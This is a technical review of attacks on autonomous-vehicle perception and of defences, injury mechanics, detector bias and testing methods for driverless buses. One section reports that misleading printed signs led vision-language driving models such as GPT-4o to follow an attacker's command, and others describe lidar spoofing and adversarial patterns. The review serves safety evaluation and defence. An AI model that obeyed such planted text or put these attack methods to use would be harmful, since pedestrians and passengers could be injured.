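In the best-known sign attack, from 2018, researchers put stickers on a stop sign and a recognition model misread it. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a car detect a stop sign where there was none. They hid an adversarial pattern in a picture of a red flower and put the picture on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. The car ran Simlingo, a driving model that uses a language model to interpret the camera image.

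The model detected a stop sign an average of 10.1 times per run when one standing pedestrian wore a plain shirt, and 18.2 times when the pedestrian wore the pattern. Yet the car did not stop for a false sign in any of 10 runs, nor did it when the pedestrian walked. It also did not stop when two standing pedestrians each wore half of the pattern. When the two walked along with the car and stayed in view, it stopped in 5 of 10 runs.

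The adversarial part of the pattern may have contributed little. The same flower without it produced 19.2 stop-sign reports with one standing pedestrian, and 3 stops in 10 runs with two walking pedestrians. Two plain shirts produced 1 stop. Ten runs are too few to distinguish the 5 stops with the adversarial pattern from the 3 without it, so the main cause could be that a red flower looks a bit like a stop sign. In that case, two passengers walking to a bus stop in shirts with a similar flower could cause the same error by accident.

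The researchers also had trouble finding a driving model to test, because a false stop sign can't disturb a model that ignores real ones. Of the 27 models available in their toolkit, only Simlingo stopped properly at stop signs.

### False and missing lidar points

Lidar works in the dark, but an attacker can send laser pulses at the sensor. These can create points where there is no object or suppress points from a real one. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated both attacks in 195 real driving sequences of about 20 seconds each, recorded by Waymo vehicles, and tested nine detection models.

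Adding false points produced a phantom vehicle in 7% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the attack. Removing points was more effective, hiding a real vehicle in 50% to 100% of cases. The second range may overstate the danger, because the study counted a vehicle as hidden unless the model's box overlapped the true one by at least 70%. A bus would probably still brake for a box that was slightly out of place.

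Models that did better on ordinary data were usually better at coping with missing points but worse at rejecting false ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the trouble with false points partly to a common training method, in which engineers copy recorded vehicles into other scenes to give the model more examples. The model learns to accept vehicles that do not belong there, and a phantom made from a recorded vehicle looks much the same. For most models and attacks, at least a fifth of the phantoms had a confidence above 0.7, so a threshold high enough to remove them would also remove real vehicles.

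The team has not yet confirmed the results with real lasers. It took the removal rates from earlier hardware experiments, but real attacks might still change the ranking of the models.

### Text that a driving model reads as an instruction

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and writes out what the vehicle should do. Such a model can read a "road closed" sign it wasn't trained on, but it can also read a sign that someone put up to mislead it.

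*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading signs on DriveLM, a driving system that asks a language model a series of questions about six camera images. In a typical scene, the vehicle stood at a crossing while people walked in front of it. With GPT-4o as the language model, the system chose the attacker's command in 81.9% of cases on images not used to design the signs, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With the smaller InternVL2.5, the rate was 51.3%, but it was already 33.1% without a sign, so more of that rate is due to the model's poor driving than to the attack.

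The team then printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car. Another robot was parked in front of the car. GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the other robot and in 92.5% when the sign stood nearby, compared with 4.3% when there was no sign. One of its written explanations mentioned the possible collision but still recommended moving forward because the sign suggested it was safe.

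A pattern without words can also mislead a driving model. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed a pattern on the advertising panel of a simulated bus shelter beside a pedestrian crossing. Three vision-language driving models recommended the unsafe action in 68% to 73% of the images taken during the approach. In this test and a similar one on a motorway, the errors lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 images in a row, or roughly three to four seconds, which is too long to dismiss as a momentary glitch. The tests measured recommendations, not collisions.

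Ordinary street features may be enough to mislead a driving model. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) tested LMDrive, a vision-language driving model, in eight simulated scenes whose surroundings could be mistaken for lane markings. The model went wrong in 77.5% of runs with these illusions and 11.25% without them.

GPT-4o and the other models in these tests are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact rates are out of date. Newer models don't necessarily improve in a simple way. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-5 read text in images very well but hardly ever acted on it. In one of their tests, it followed none of the misleading instructions and only 3.7% of the useful ones. A bus that behaved like this would ignore both a fake sign and a real warning about wet paint or a closed road.

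### When does a perception error change the driving?

A single wrong image rarely matters. Tracking software compares several images before it accepts or drops an object, other sensors may give different readings, and a map can supply what the camera misses. An attack with a high success rate against a model can therefore have very little effect on the vehicle.

The clearest evidence comes from commercial cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether three published attacks could hide stop signs and speed limits from four popular car models. It covered 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, with three runs each. The attack never worked in 28 of them. It worked every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported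 an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar machine-learning models.

The main reason seems to be memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign for at least a minute after the researchers had covered it, and dropped it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed during the whole approach. To create a false one, it has to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If the attack succeeds with probability s in every stretch, then

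P(sign stays hidden) = sᵐ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

For s = 50% and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the false sign 97% of the time, even though both fool the model equally often. The researchers applied a more detailed version of this calculation to outdoor measurements with research models:

| Hiding attack | Known model, average per image | Known model, whole approach | Unfamiliar models, average per image | Unfamiliar models, whole approach |
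|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

These results are reassuring about hidden signs, with two reservations. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors in different stretches are independent, but images from one approach share the same light and dirt on the lens, so an error in one stretch makes an error in the next more likely. The cars also drove at only 8 km/h, which gave them over 20 seconds to detect a sign from 50 metres away, while a shuttle at 25 km/h would have about seven.

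A bus on a fixed route can store all permanent signs on its map, so hiding a stop sign achieves nothing. The map can also store where each traffic light is, but not which colour it is showing, and a remembered reading may be wrong because the light changes.

Errors can also disappear further along the chain. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) examined vehicles that share their sensor data by radio, with one of them sending false data. The tracking software absorbed a very small shift in an object's position almost completely. When a phantom car cut in far enough ahead, the victim vehicle's perception software accepted it, but the planning software did not make the vehicle brake. In one simulated case, however, a phantom car cutting in made the victim brake to 18 km/h. In two others, the false data hid a real obstacle and the victim hit it, at 12.3 km/h and 13.5 km/h.

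Physical patterns also seem to have a limited effect on driving. *Off the Rails* (2026) found that printable patches lowered one planning model's driving score by at most 3.3%, while direct changes to the digital image lowered it substantially. The paper cautions that the small figure doesn't prove robustness, since the patch had to work in every scene and a more specialised one might be more effective.

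Other experiments suggest the opposite. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) disturbed only the cameras of two simulated driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, and left all other sensors intact. The driving score still fell by up to 99%, and even occasional disturbances could cause severe failures. Combining sensors evidently doesn't help much if the model has learned to rely on the one that fails. However, a 99% drop can mean either a blocked service or a crash, because the score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence. A car that completes the route but hits a pedestrian gets 50 out of 100, while a car that stops safely after 1% of the route gets 1. The test also used only one route, which was 1,130 metres long.

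The effect of an attack is hard to measure when the vehicle already drives badly. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that write out their reasoning and found about three or four additional collisions, depending on where the attack entered. In some runs, the attack pushed a vehicle that was already going wrong onto a different path, so one failure masked another.

Correct perception doesn't guarantee safe driving either. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) analysed simulated collisions between a driving model, DiffusionDrive, and other road users on a dangerous course. In 95.9% of them, the model had detected the other road user beforehand, so better cameras would have prevented few of those crashes. The share stayed between 89% and 98% under stricter and looser definitions of "detected".

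These findings are hard to combine into one rate because the studies use different vehicles, attacks and definitions of failure. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) noted a lack of research into why some attacks on models never affect the vehicle. The memory effect in commercial cars is one good explanation for signs, but for pedestrians and traffic lights, an operator would have to test the complete vehicle.

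### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is a plausibility check, such as the earlier limit on the number of signs in one view. Another check compares each new scan with what the vehicle detected a moment ago, since a parked van can't vanish. Zhang and colleagues built this kind of memory into a lidar model, where it helped to fill gaps left by removal attacks but did little to reject convincing false points. In the most favourable test, it reduced the success rate of removal attacks from 86.8% to 82.3%. In most other tests, the improvement was less than a percentage point, and attacks that added false points succeeded about three percentage points more often on average.

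Longer memory also has limits, because several models in the study that combined 4 to 32 successive scans relied mostly on the newest one. For a model that used four, a single manipulated scan raised the success rate of a removal attack from zero to about 47%. The model recovered quickly, with the rate falling to about 15% once the newest scan was clean again, even though the three older scans were still false.

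*Comparison between sensors* works best if one attack can't reach both. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) showed in *D-SLAMSpoof* that false lidar points can shift a vehicle's computed position even in streets with many landmarks. They detected the attack and reduced the error by comparing that position with one calculated from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation and don't respond to laser light. Most vehicles already have such sensors, so the extra cost should be low.

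Simply feeding two sensors into one model is less effective. The one camera-lidar model that Zhang and colleagues tested accepted phantoms in 11% to 37% of cases, about as often as the better lidar-only models, although the camera image showed no vehicle there. A stricter rule could reject any object that only one sensor detects, but *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) explains that this is risky because cameras miss real objects in low light or behind obstructions. Mismatches therefore often occur without an attack. The paper's attack uses mirrors to create lidar objects that have no visible counterpart, and a cautious vehicle may respond with emergency braking.

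*Input purification* tries to remove the attacker's changes before the model receives the image. Simple methods compress the image or reduce its number of colours. More complex ones use a second network to reconstruct it, which Chang and colleagues say usually takes a long time. Attackers can design their pixel changes to survive compression. When Chang and colleagues did this, the success rate against the known model stayed at 94.2%, and the rate against InternVL rose from 3.3% to 12%. Purification also does not help against a printed sign, because the sign is part of the scene.

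One defence for vision-language models uses one model to list the instructions visible in the scene, a second to judge whether to follow them, and then a third to make the plan. With GPT-4o, this reduced the share of misleading instructions followed from 8% to 0.7% and raised the share of useful ones followed from 65% to 99%. GPT-5 went from following 3.7% of useful instructions to 97%, but the small DeepSeek model reached only 38%. The defence adds two steps to every decision. The delay hardly matters in image editing, but a moving bus travels several metres in that time.

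*Anomaly detection* leaves the driving model unchanged and adds an alarm. The detector built by Sahu and colleagues compares images from three cameras with overlapping views and checks each image against the previous one. They report that it was more accurate and needed less computation than existing methods. However, they trained and tested it on the same three attacks, so its performance is weak evidence of how well it would detect a new one. They suggest responding to an alarm with a safe stop, which again lets an attacker halt the bus.

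*Adversarial training* changes the model itself. For each training image, engineers first search for the most harmful small change and then adjust the weights w to reduce the loss on the changed image:

minimise over w the average of [maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

The inner search must be repeated as the weights change, which makes training much slower. The model is usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, and it is best protected against the kind of change it trained on, so a model hardened against faint pixel noise may still fail on a sticker. Training seems the right place to deal with phantom vehicles, since pasting vehicles into training scenes helped create that weakness. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that new architectures alone won't be enough.

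Attackers who know about any of these defences can design attacks to evade it. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that such adaptive attacks can beat detectors like theirs, but argue that the attacks may take too much computation to work against a vehicle in real time. This argument is weaker for a bus than for a private car, because a fixed route and timetable would let an attacker do much of the computation in advance.

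## How can a wrong input injure people?

A wrong input injures people only through the way the vehicle moves. If the perception system misses a person, the vehicle can hit them. The vehicle brakes when the system reports a person who isn't there, which endangers standing passengers and the traffic behind. Engineers can make either error rarer, but doing so usually makes the other more common.

### Missed and imagined people

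The detector's confidence threshold sets the balance between the two errors. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) judges detectors at a fixed threshold by two standard measures:

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

TP is the number of real objects detected, FN is the number missed, and FP is the number of detections that match no real object. Raising the threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

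*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of 194,909 pedestrians detectors missed in street images from 31 European cities. The table shows the share missed by YOLOv12-S, a fast general-purpose detector, and Cascade R-CNN, which was trained specifically on pedestrians.

| Threshold | YOLOv12-S | Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 5.6% |
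| 0.50 | 31.3% | 8.1% |
| 0.75 | 62.0% | 10.8% |

Out of 100 pedestrians, YOLOv12-S would therefore find about 80 at a threshold of 0.25 and 38 at 0.75, so recall falls from 80% to 38%. The study did not compare false alarms, but if there were 60 at the lower threshold and 2 at the higher one, precision would rise from 57% to 95%. Cascade R-CNN's recall falls far less as the threshold rises, so a better detector greatly reduces the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

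The bicycle study treats recall as the more important measure for vulnerable road users, because a miss is worse than a false alarm. That rule is sensible for a car with belted passengers, but less clearly so for a bus full of standing people, where a false alarm can injure several of them at once.

Planning software can slow the bus gently for a doubtful object and brake hard only for a confirmed one. It can also wait until several images in a row show the object, but this delays its response. If the camera delivers ten images a second and the software requires five, the fifth arrives 0.4 seconds after the first. A bus at 40 km/h covers 4.4 metres in that time.

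### What a late detection costs

The distance a bus needs to stop is

d = vt + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed in metres per second, t the delay between detection and braking, and a the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the bus needs about 7.9 metres at 20 km/h and 26.1 metres at 40 km/h. Doubling the speed more than triples the distance, because the braking part grows with the square of the speed.

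If detection comes one second late, the bus needs another 5.6 metres to stop at 20 km/h and another 11.1 metres at 40 km/h. Suppose a person is standing where the bus would have stopped if detection had been on time. At 40 km/h, the late bus has 9.5 metres left for braking and hits the person at about 29 km/h. At 20 km/h, it reaches the person before the brakes act and hits them at the full 20 km/h. Low speed makes the collision less severe, but it doesn't prevent one if detection is late and the person is already close.

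Braking at 6 metres per second squared would shorten the stop from 40 km/h to about 16 metres, but passenger safety limits how hard the vehicle can brake. Someone standing upright and facing forward has a centre of mass about a metre above the floor and perhaps 12 centimetres behind their toes. Unless they hold on or take a step, they start to tip when the vehicle brakes at roughly 9.8 × 0.12 / 1, or 1.2 metres per second squared. Even the moderate braking in these examples would therefore topple an unprepared passenger, and emergency braking that saves a pedestrian could injure people on board.

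### Time to collision

Few tests end in a collision, so testers also measure how close the vehicle came to one. *Time to collision* is the time left before two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. For a bus approaching someone in its lane, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. With a gap of 22 metres and a closing speed of 40 km/h, it is about two seconds.

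Testers usually record the lowest time to collision in each run and count a conflict if it falls below a limit. *VLM-VPI* (2026), a simulation study of automated vehicles and pedestrians, sets the limit at 2.0 seconds. When the controller used the same settings for everyone, the runs with children produced 10 conflicts, and the lowest time to collision averaged 3.6 seconds. When it used a larger safety factor for children and reacted earlier, conflicts fell to 4 and the average rose to 4.3 seconds. The conflict count is more useful than the average because both averages were well above the limit even though conflicts occurred.

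A limit of two seconds doesn't suit every vehicle, however. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the least time a bus needs to stop for a stationary person:

t + v / (2a)

With the same delay and braking as before, this is 1.4 seconds at 20 km/h but 2.35 seconds at 40 km/h. Above about 32 km/h, the bus could stay within the two-second limit and still be unable to stop. A bus operator should therefore probably vary the limit with speed.

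Time to collision is also a poor measure of the risk from a vehicle following close behind. Just before the Gothenburg collision, the tram was 12 metres behind the bus and only about 1 km/h faster, so the time to collision was around 43 seconds. But the tram would cover those 12 metres in 1.5 seconds, so its driver had very little time to react once the bus braked hard. Tests of imagined objects also need to record this time gap.

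*Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses time to collision as part of a broader driving score. It tested seven driving models in reconstructed street scenes, to which it added pedestrians who moved dangerously. The average score fell from 88.8 to 47.4. The models still stayed within the drivable area almost perfectly, but they collided more often and came closer to collisions. Route completion dropped the most because a collision ended the run. The scenes were designed to be dangerous, so the result doesn't indicate how often such a model would hit someone in ordinary traffic.

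### Whom do detectors miss?

Some people are more likely than others to be the one a detector misses. The main early study is Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, who tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Splitting the results by time of day shows how much darkness added:

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
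|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The night figure for children is rough because it is based on only about 70 children, but the daytime gap is hard to dismiss. Li and colleagues suggest that size is the cause, because children fill a smaller part of the image and the detectors also tended to miss adults who looked small in the distance. Better detectors did not remove the gap. Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children.

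Later work suggests that detection systems still recognise children poorly. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combined cameras and lidar with large pre-trained vision models. Its average precision was 90.7 out of 100 for adults but 29.8 for children, and two earlier methods scored 5.3 and 8.8 for children. However, average precision also penalises wrong labels, and in one example a lidar-only model detected a child but labelled it an adult. A bus would still brake in that case, though it might misjudge what the child would do next. FOMO-3D is also too slow to run in a moving vehicle.

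The evidence on skin tone is more reassuring. Li and colleagues found an overall gap of 0.44 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed people with lighter skin more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Only one image collection, from the United States, had enough variety for this comparison. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) also found no significant skin-tone bias in a newer detector, YOLO11, but tested it on general photographs rather than street scenes. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite an older study that found lower precision for people with darker skin in poor light, so operators should still check for skin-tone bias at night on their own routes.

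Detectors are more likely to miss a person who is partly hidden, and the effect depends on which part of the body is hidden. At a threshold of 0.25, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that a hidden hip, knee or ankle, the parts a parked car hides, raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points. A hidden shoulder, elbow or wrist raised it by 12.2 points, and a hidden eye, ear or nose by 4.7. The miss rate was also 6.8 points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people in a walking pose, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind. Both findings are a problem for a bus, which regularly meets people waiting at a stop or crossing the road in front of it.

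How well a detector recognizes wheelchair users depends heavily on its training data. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) tested lidar detectors on a large American driving dataset, and the best model overall scored 75.9 for pedestrians and 7.8 for wheelchairs. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) trained camera detectors on thousands of images of people with mobility aids. Its best model scored 72.2 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44.1 for pedestrians without an aid and 8.8 for people with canes. The low lidar score is therefore probably due more to a shortage of examples than to wheelchairs being hard to see.

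The detectors often mistook cane users for ordinary pedestrians, which makes their low score for canes less alarming, since a bus should stop for both. The mistake could still matter if the bus's software predicts that the person will clear the road quickly. When people were partly hidden, the best model's average precision fell from 56.0 to 13.4 but its recall did not fall, so here too the problem was mostly surplus or mislabelled detections. Liu and colleagues used a camera on a four-metre pole to film students acting as users of mobility aids, so an operator would have to repeat the test from the height of a bus.

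Even a dataset with many wheelchairs may not represent every type. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026), every model recognised powered wheelchairs less reliably than manual ones. The test set contained only 47 images of powered wheelchairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Injuries and near misses

An accident much like the red-light scenario happened in Tallinn on 26 October 2026. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that a delivery robot drove onto a crossing against a red light at around 6 pm. A city bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. Tallinn Transport said up to nine people were injured, and *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) also gives nine.

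Starship said the robot misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. Its explanation doesn't involve an attack. The accident shows how many people one sharp stop can injure, but it isn't evidence against automated buses, because a human drove the bus and the obstacle was real.

A much gentler stop injured a passenger in Columbus, Ohio, in February 2020. An automated shuttle built by the French company EasyMile was travelling at 7.1 mph (11 km/h) when it stopped suddenly, and the passenger slid from a seat to the floor. Smart Columbus (2020), which ran the service, traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering. The problem was therefore in vehicle control, not in the shuttle falsely detecting an obstacle. According to Insurance Journal's *Self-Driving EasyMile Shuttles Suspended After Passenger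 Injury in Ohio* (2020), EasyMile said the shuttle had made an emergency stop as programmed. The US road safety regulator suspended passenger service on 16 of the company's shuttles in 10 states.

Mass Transit's *Slight deviation in steering caused February sudden stop incident* (2020) reported that Smart Columbus planned to add seat belts before the shuttle returned, and that technical adjustments would reduce sudden stops but not prevent them entirely. Belts are probably the more dependable fix because they protect passengers whatever the reason for the stop.

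In the best-known shuttle collision, the sensors detected the person. On 26 August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette hit a visually impaired athlete who was about to use a pedestrian crossing in the Paralympic village in Tokyo (Toyota, 2021). The Drive reported that the shuttle had stopped at a T-junction and that its human operator was turning at 1 or 2 km/h. Toyota said the vehicle was under manual control, according to The Next Web's *Toyota's e-Palette hits a blind Paralympian* (2021).

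Insurance Journal's *Toyota to Restart Paralympic Village Driverless Vehicles Following Accident* (2021) cites Toyota's account that the vehicle's sensor detected a pedestrian and triggered the automatic brake, and the operator also braked, but the vehicle touched the pedestrian before it stopped. The pedestrian, judoka Aramitsu Kitazono, suffered cuts and bruises and had to withdraw from his event.

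At 2 km/h, the stopping formula gives a distance of only about 33 centimetres, but the stop takes almost 0.7 seconds, and a person at normal walking pace covers nearly a metre in that time. Someone who can't see the vehicle may keep walking towards it, so a test with a stationary dummy would not reveal this danger. Toyota (2021) announced the restart four days later and said safety in the village depended on pedestrians, vehicles and infrastructure, including human guides.

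Human intervention also preceded a worse accident in the Japanese village of Yahiko in April 2026. The operator of an automated bus switched to manual driving, and the bus then mounted the pavement and injured two pedestrians. The step that failed was the handover to a person, which most safety plans for such buses treat as the remedy. The Machine Record's *Yahiko Village autonomous bus Miko-pyon-go collided with two pedestrians in April 2026* summarises the draft report that a village committee discussed on 26 November. The committee criticised the risk assessment, the training for manual intervention, the unclear division of duties with the contractor and a culture that put results ahead of safety.

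Two other Japanese cases this year ended without injuries. In Toyooka, an automated bus on its first day of public service detected an oncoming lorry, steered left to avoid it and scraped a stone wall, according to The Machine Record's *An autonomous bus struck a stone wall on its first day*. Since the bus had detected the lorry, the error was probably in planning or localisation. In Tokyo, a shuttle with automated functions hit the kerb of a median strip in February. The city government could not say whether the software or the driver had been steering, according to The Machine Record's *A Tokyo Metropolitan Government autonomous-function shuttle bus struck a median-strip curb*. Without reliable logs, investigators can't identify what failed, let alone rule out an attack.

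None of the explanations for the other accidents involves an attack. In Toyooka, in the Paralympic village and in the Gothenburg collision, the vehicle had detected the other party. This fits the earlier simulation, in which a driving model had detected nearly all the road users it hit. A few accidents that reached the news are a poor sample, but they suggest that testing only perception will miss much of the danger.

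### Injury rates

Accident reports alone can't show whether driverless buses are more dangerous than ordinary ones, because that requires accident rates, such as accidents per kilometre driven, and a fair comparison group.

The evidence is much better for robotaxis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered driverless trips up to January 2025. It found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 82% fewer with injured cyclists than human-driven vehicles in the same areas. The researchers worked for Waymo, and the figures are almost two years old, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. Like Waymo's ride counts, these figures are of little use for judging the risk of falls inside a bus.

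Bus pilots have covered far shorter distances. The operator Nobina recorded no injuries in its shuttle project in Barkarby, Sweden, according to The Machine Record's *An inattentive driver drove into a Nobina self-driving bus in Barkarby*. A record like this is welcome but proves less than it seems to. If injuries happen at random at a rate of r per kilometre, the probability of having none in n kilometres is

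P(no injuries) = e^(−rn)

If injuries occur independently at an average rate of r per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in n kilometres falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If a shuttle drives 100 kilometres a day for a year, or 36,500 kilometres, without injuring anyone, the operator can therefore rule out only rates above 3 / 36,500, or about one injury every 12,000 kilometres, at the 95% confidence level. Waymo's study covered about 91 million kilometres.

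Driverless buses should be compared with human-driven buses on similar routes, and injury counts should include passengers who fall when the bus hits nothing, because crash statistics can easily omit them. It would be fairer to divide by passenger-kilometres than by vehicle-kilometres, because a full city bus exposes many more people to each sharp stop than a 12-seat shuttle does. Even then, a shuttle on which everyone wears a seatbelt might have a lower injury rate simply because nobody is standing.

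## How do testers find the inputs that make a vehicle fail?

Ordinary driving reveals rare failures too slowly. A shuttle could cover 100 kilometres a day for years before its camera image froze while a pedestrian was on a crossing, so testers create that combination on purpose. They do most of this work in simulators, where a collision injures nobody, and try only a few cases on a real vehicle.

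One of the best-documented examples is iseAuto, a driverless shuttle that Tallinn University of Technology developed and runs on its campus. Its driving software is largely open source, so researchers could trace which module went wrong first, which outsiders can rarely do with a commercial vehicle.

### From a simulator to the street

In *Scenario-based Validation of Safety and Performance of an Autonomous Vehicle*, Malayjerdi (2023) distinguishes two levels of simulation. A *low-fidelity* simulator skips the sensors and gives the planning software a finished list of objects and a position. It runs quickly but can't reveal errors in perception. A *high-fidelity* simulator uses a game engine to draw the street and compute what each camera and lidar would record. The vehicle's driving software then runs on this artificial data, which is called software-in-the-loop simulation. For the iseAuto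 shuttle, the team built a *digital twin*, a virtual copy with the same dimensions and sensor positions, and also copied the streets where it drives.

Even a good game engine simplifies how light and laser pulses behave on wet asphalt, glass or a dirty lens. The software also runs on a desktop computer, so the simulation doesn't show whether the shuttle's own computer would finish its calculations in time.

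In a hardware-in-the-loop bench, engineers connect the real on-board computer, control units and wiring to a simulator. They can then feed the computer a frozen camera image and measure how long it takes to reject the image and send a brake command. But the bench has no tyres that could slip, and its sensor data is usually artificial. Roberts (2025), in *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software*, points out that few such benches include lidar, cameras and the powerful computers that driving software needs.

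On a closed track, the complete vehicle drives with real sensors and brakes, and soft dummies can take the place of pedestrians. Each run takes time and money, so testers can repeat a case only a few times. Public roads expose the vehicle to situations nobody thought to simulate, such as a child chasing a ball between two buses. But testers can't responsibly blind a bus's sensors among real pedestrians, so a good record on the road is weak evidence of how the bus would handle bad data.

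Testers can also combine the stages. *MetAdv* (2025) presents a platform that links a simulation to physical vehicles, and Roberts describes test tracks that send data from real drives back to the simulator to make it more accurate.

### Fault injection

*Fault injection* means deliberately changing a value in a running system and recording what happens. Testers can do this almost anywhere between sensor and brake, for example by altering a camera image, shifting an object in the perception module's object list, delaying the position data sent to the planning module, or adding noise to the measured steering angle. A change late in the chain shows how the remaining modules react, but not whether the earlier ones would have stopped such an error.

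Testers first record a fault-free run of a scene, called a golden run. They then repeat the scene with a fault injected and log when the fault started, what each module produced, how close the vehicle came to other road users and whether it finished its route. The point where the two records first differ shows where the fault began to affect the system. Even simulated drives vary from run to run, so testers need more than one golden run.

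Malayjerdi, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Combined Safety and Cybersecurity Testing Methodology for Autonomous Driving Algorithms*, began with 750 runs without any attack. They tested overtaking, one of the harder manoeuvres for a shuttle, in CARLA, an open-source high-fidelity simulator. The shuttle ran the Autoware.ai driving software with a planning module called OpenPlanner, which draws several parallel tracks along the route, rules out those that an obstacle blocks and chooses among the rest. The vehicle being overtaken drove at one of five speeds, from 1 to 2.5 metres per second, and started 15, 20 or 25 metres ahead. They ran each of the 15 combinations 50 times.

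The shuttle overtook successfully in 43.9% of runs and collided with the other vehicle in 20.4%. In the rest, it came within half a metre of the other vehicle, braked sharply or ran out of time. (The paper's text gives the failure rate as 66.1%, but its table gives 56.1%.) Small changes to the scenario could greatly affect the success rate. With a starting distance of 25 metres, it fell from 72% to 12% when the other vehicle's speed rose from 2.1 to 2.5 metres per second.

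The team then simulated a roadside device that adds false points to the lidar data and tested nine versions of this attack. In the scenario where the shuttle had been most reliable, the average success rate fell from 86% to 27.8%, and collisions rose from 4% to 34.2%. One version had almost no effect, leaving the success rate at 82%.

In the least reliable scenario, the shuttle succeeded in only 10% of normal runs, so the attack could hardly make things worse. Three of the nine rows in this scenario's results table contain only zeros, which must be an error because the outcomes should add up to 100%. In the other six rows, collisions averaged 22%, compared with 18% without an attack. Someone who tested only this scenario might have concluded that the attack was harmless.

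The team could also trace the false points through the software. One module groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters, and another tracks the clusters' outlines. Both processed the false points as a real object. OpenPlanner then treated the tracks on the left as blocked and steered the shuttle back to the right too early, towards the vehicle it was overtaking.

A similar problem occurred in the normal runs, without an attacker. When the shuttle turns, its body leans and the lidars tilt with it. The software then fails to filter out part of the road surface and reports it as an obstacle, which can cause an emergency stop. Stricter filtering would remove these false obstacles but might also remove real ones.

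### When the position is slightly wrong

In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues tested the planning module, OpenPlanner, alone in a low-fidelity simulator. They gave it a wrong or late position while the shuttle was overtaking. The small errors were about 20 to 25 centimetres and the large ones about a metre. They ran 300 normal simulations and 100 for each fault.

| Fault in the position data | Success | Collision | Emergency braking |
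|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 4.6% | 25% |
| Small sideways error | 24% | 24% | 41% |
| Medium sideways error | 2% | 5% | 82% |
| Large sideways error | 0% | 13% | 76% |
| Small lengthways error | 24% | 23% | 37% |
| Medium lengthways error | 5% | 58% | 28% |
| Large lengthways error | 0% | 34% | 52% |
| 0.3-second delay | 51% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.6-second delay | 47% | 21% | 24% |
| 1-second delay | 29% | 41% | 16% |

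OpenPlanner gives each track a penalty score, based on factors such as its distance from obstacles and from the centre of the route, and picks the track with the lowest score. If the shuttle's position is wrong, all these scores change at once, so the shuttle may keep switching tracks. Even an error of 20 to 25 centimetres, which engineers could easily mistake for ordinary noise, cut the success rate by more than half.

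The medium lengthways error caused more collisions than the large one, which more often ended in braking, so larger errors were not always more dangerous. But the team counted crashes into the kerb as braking when the lengthways error was large, so the braking column makes those results look safer than they were.

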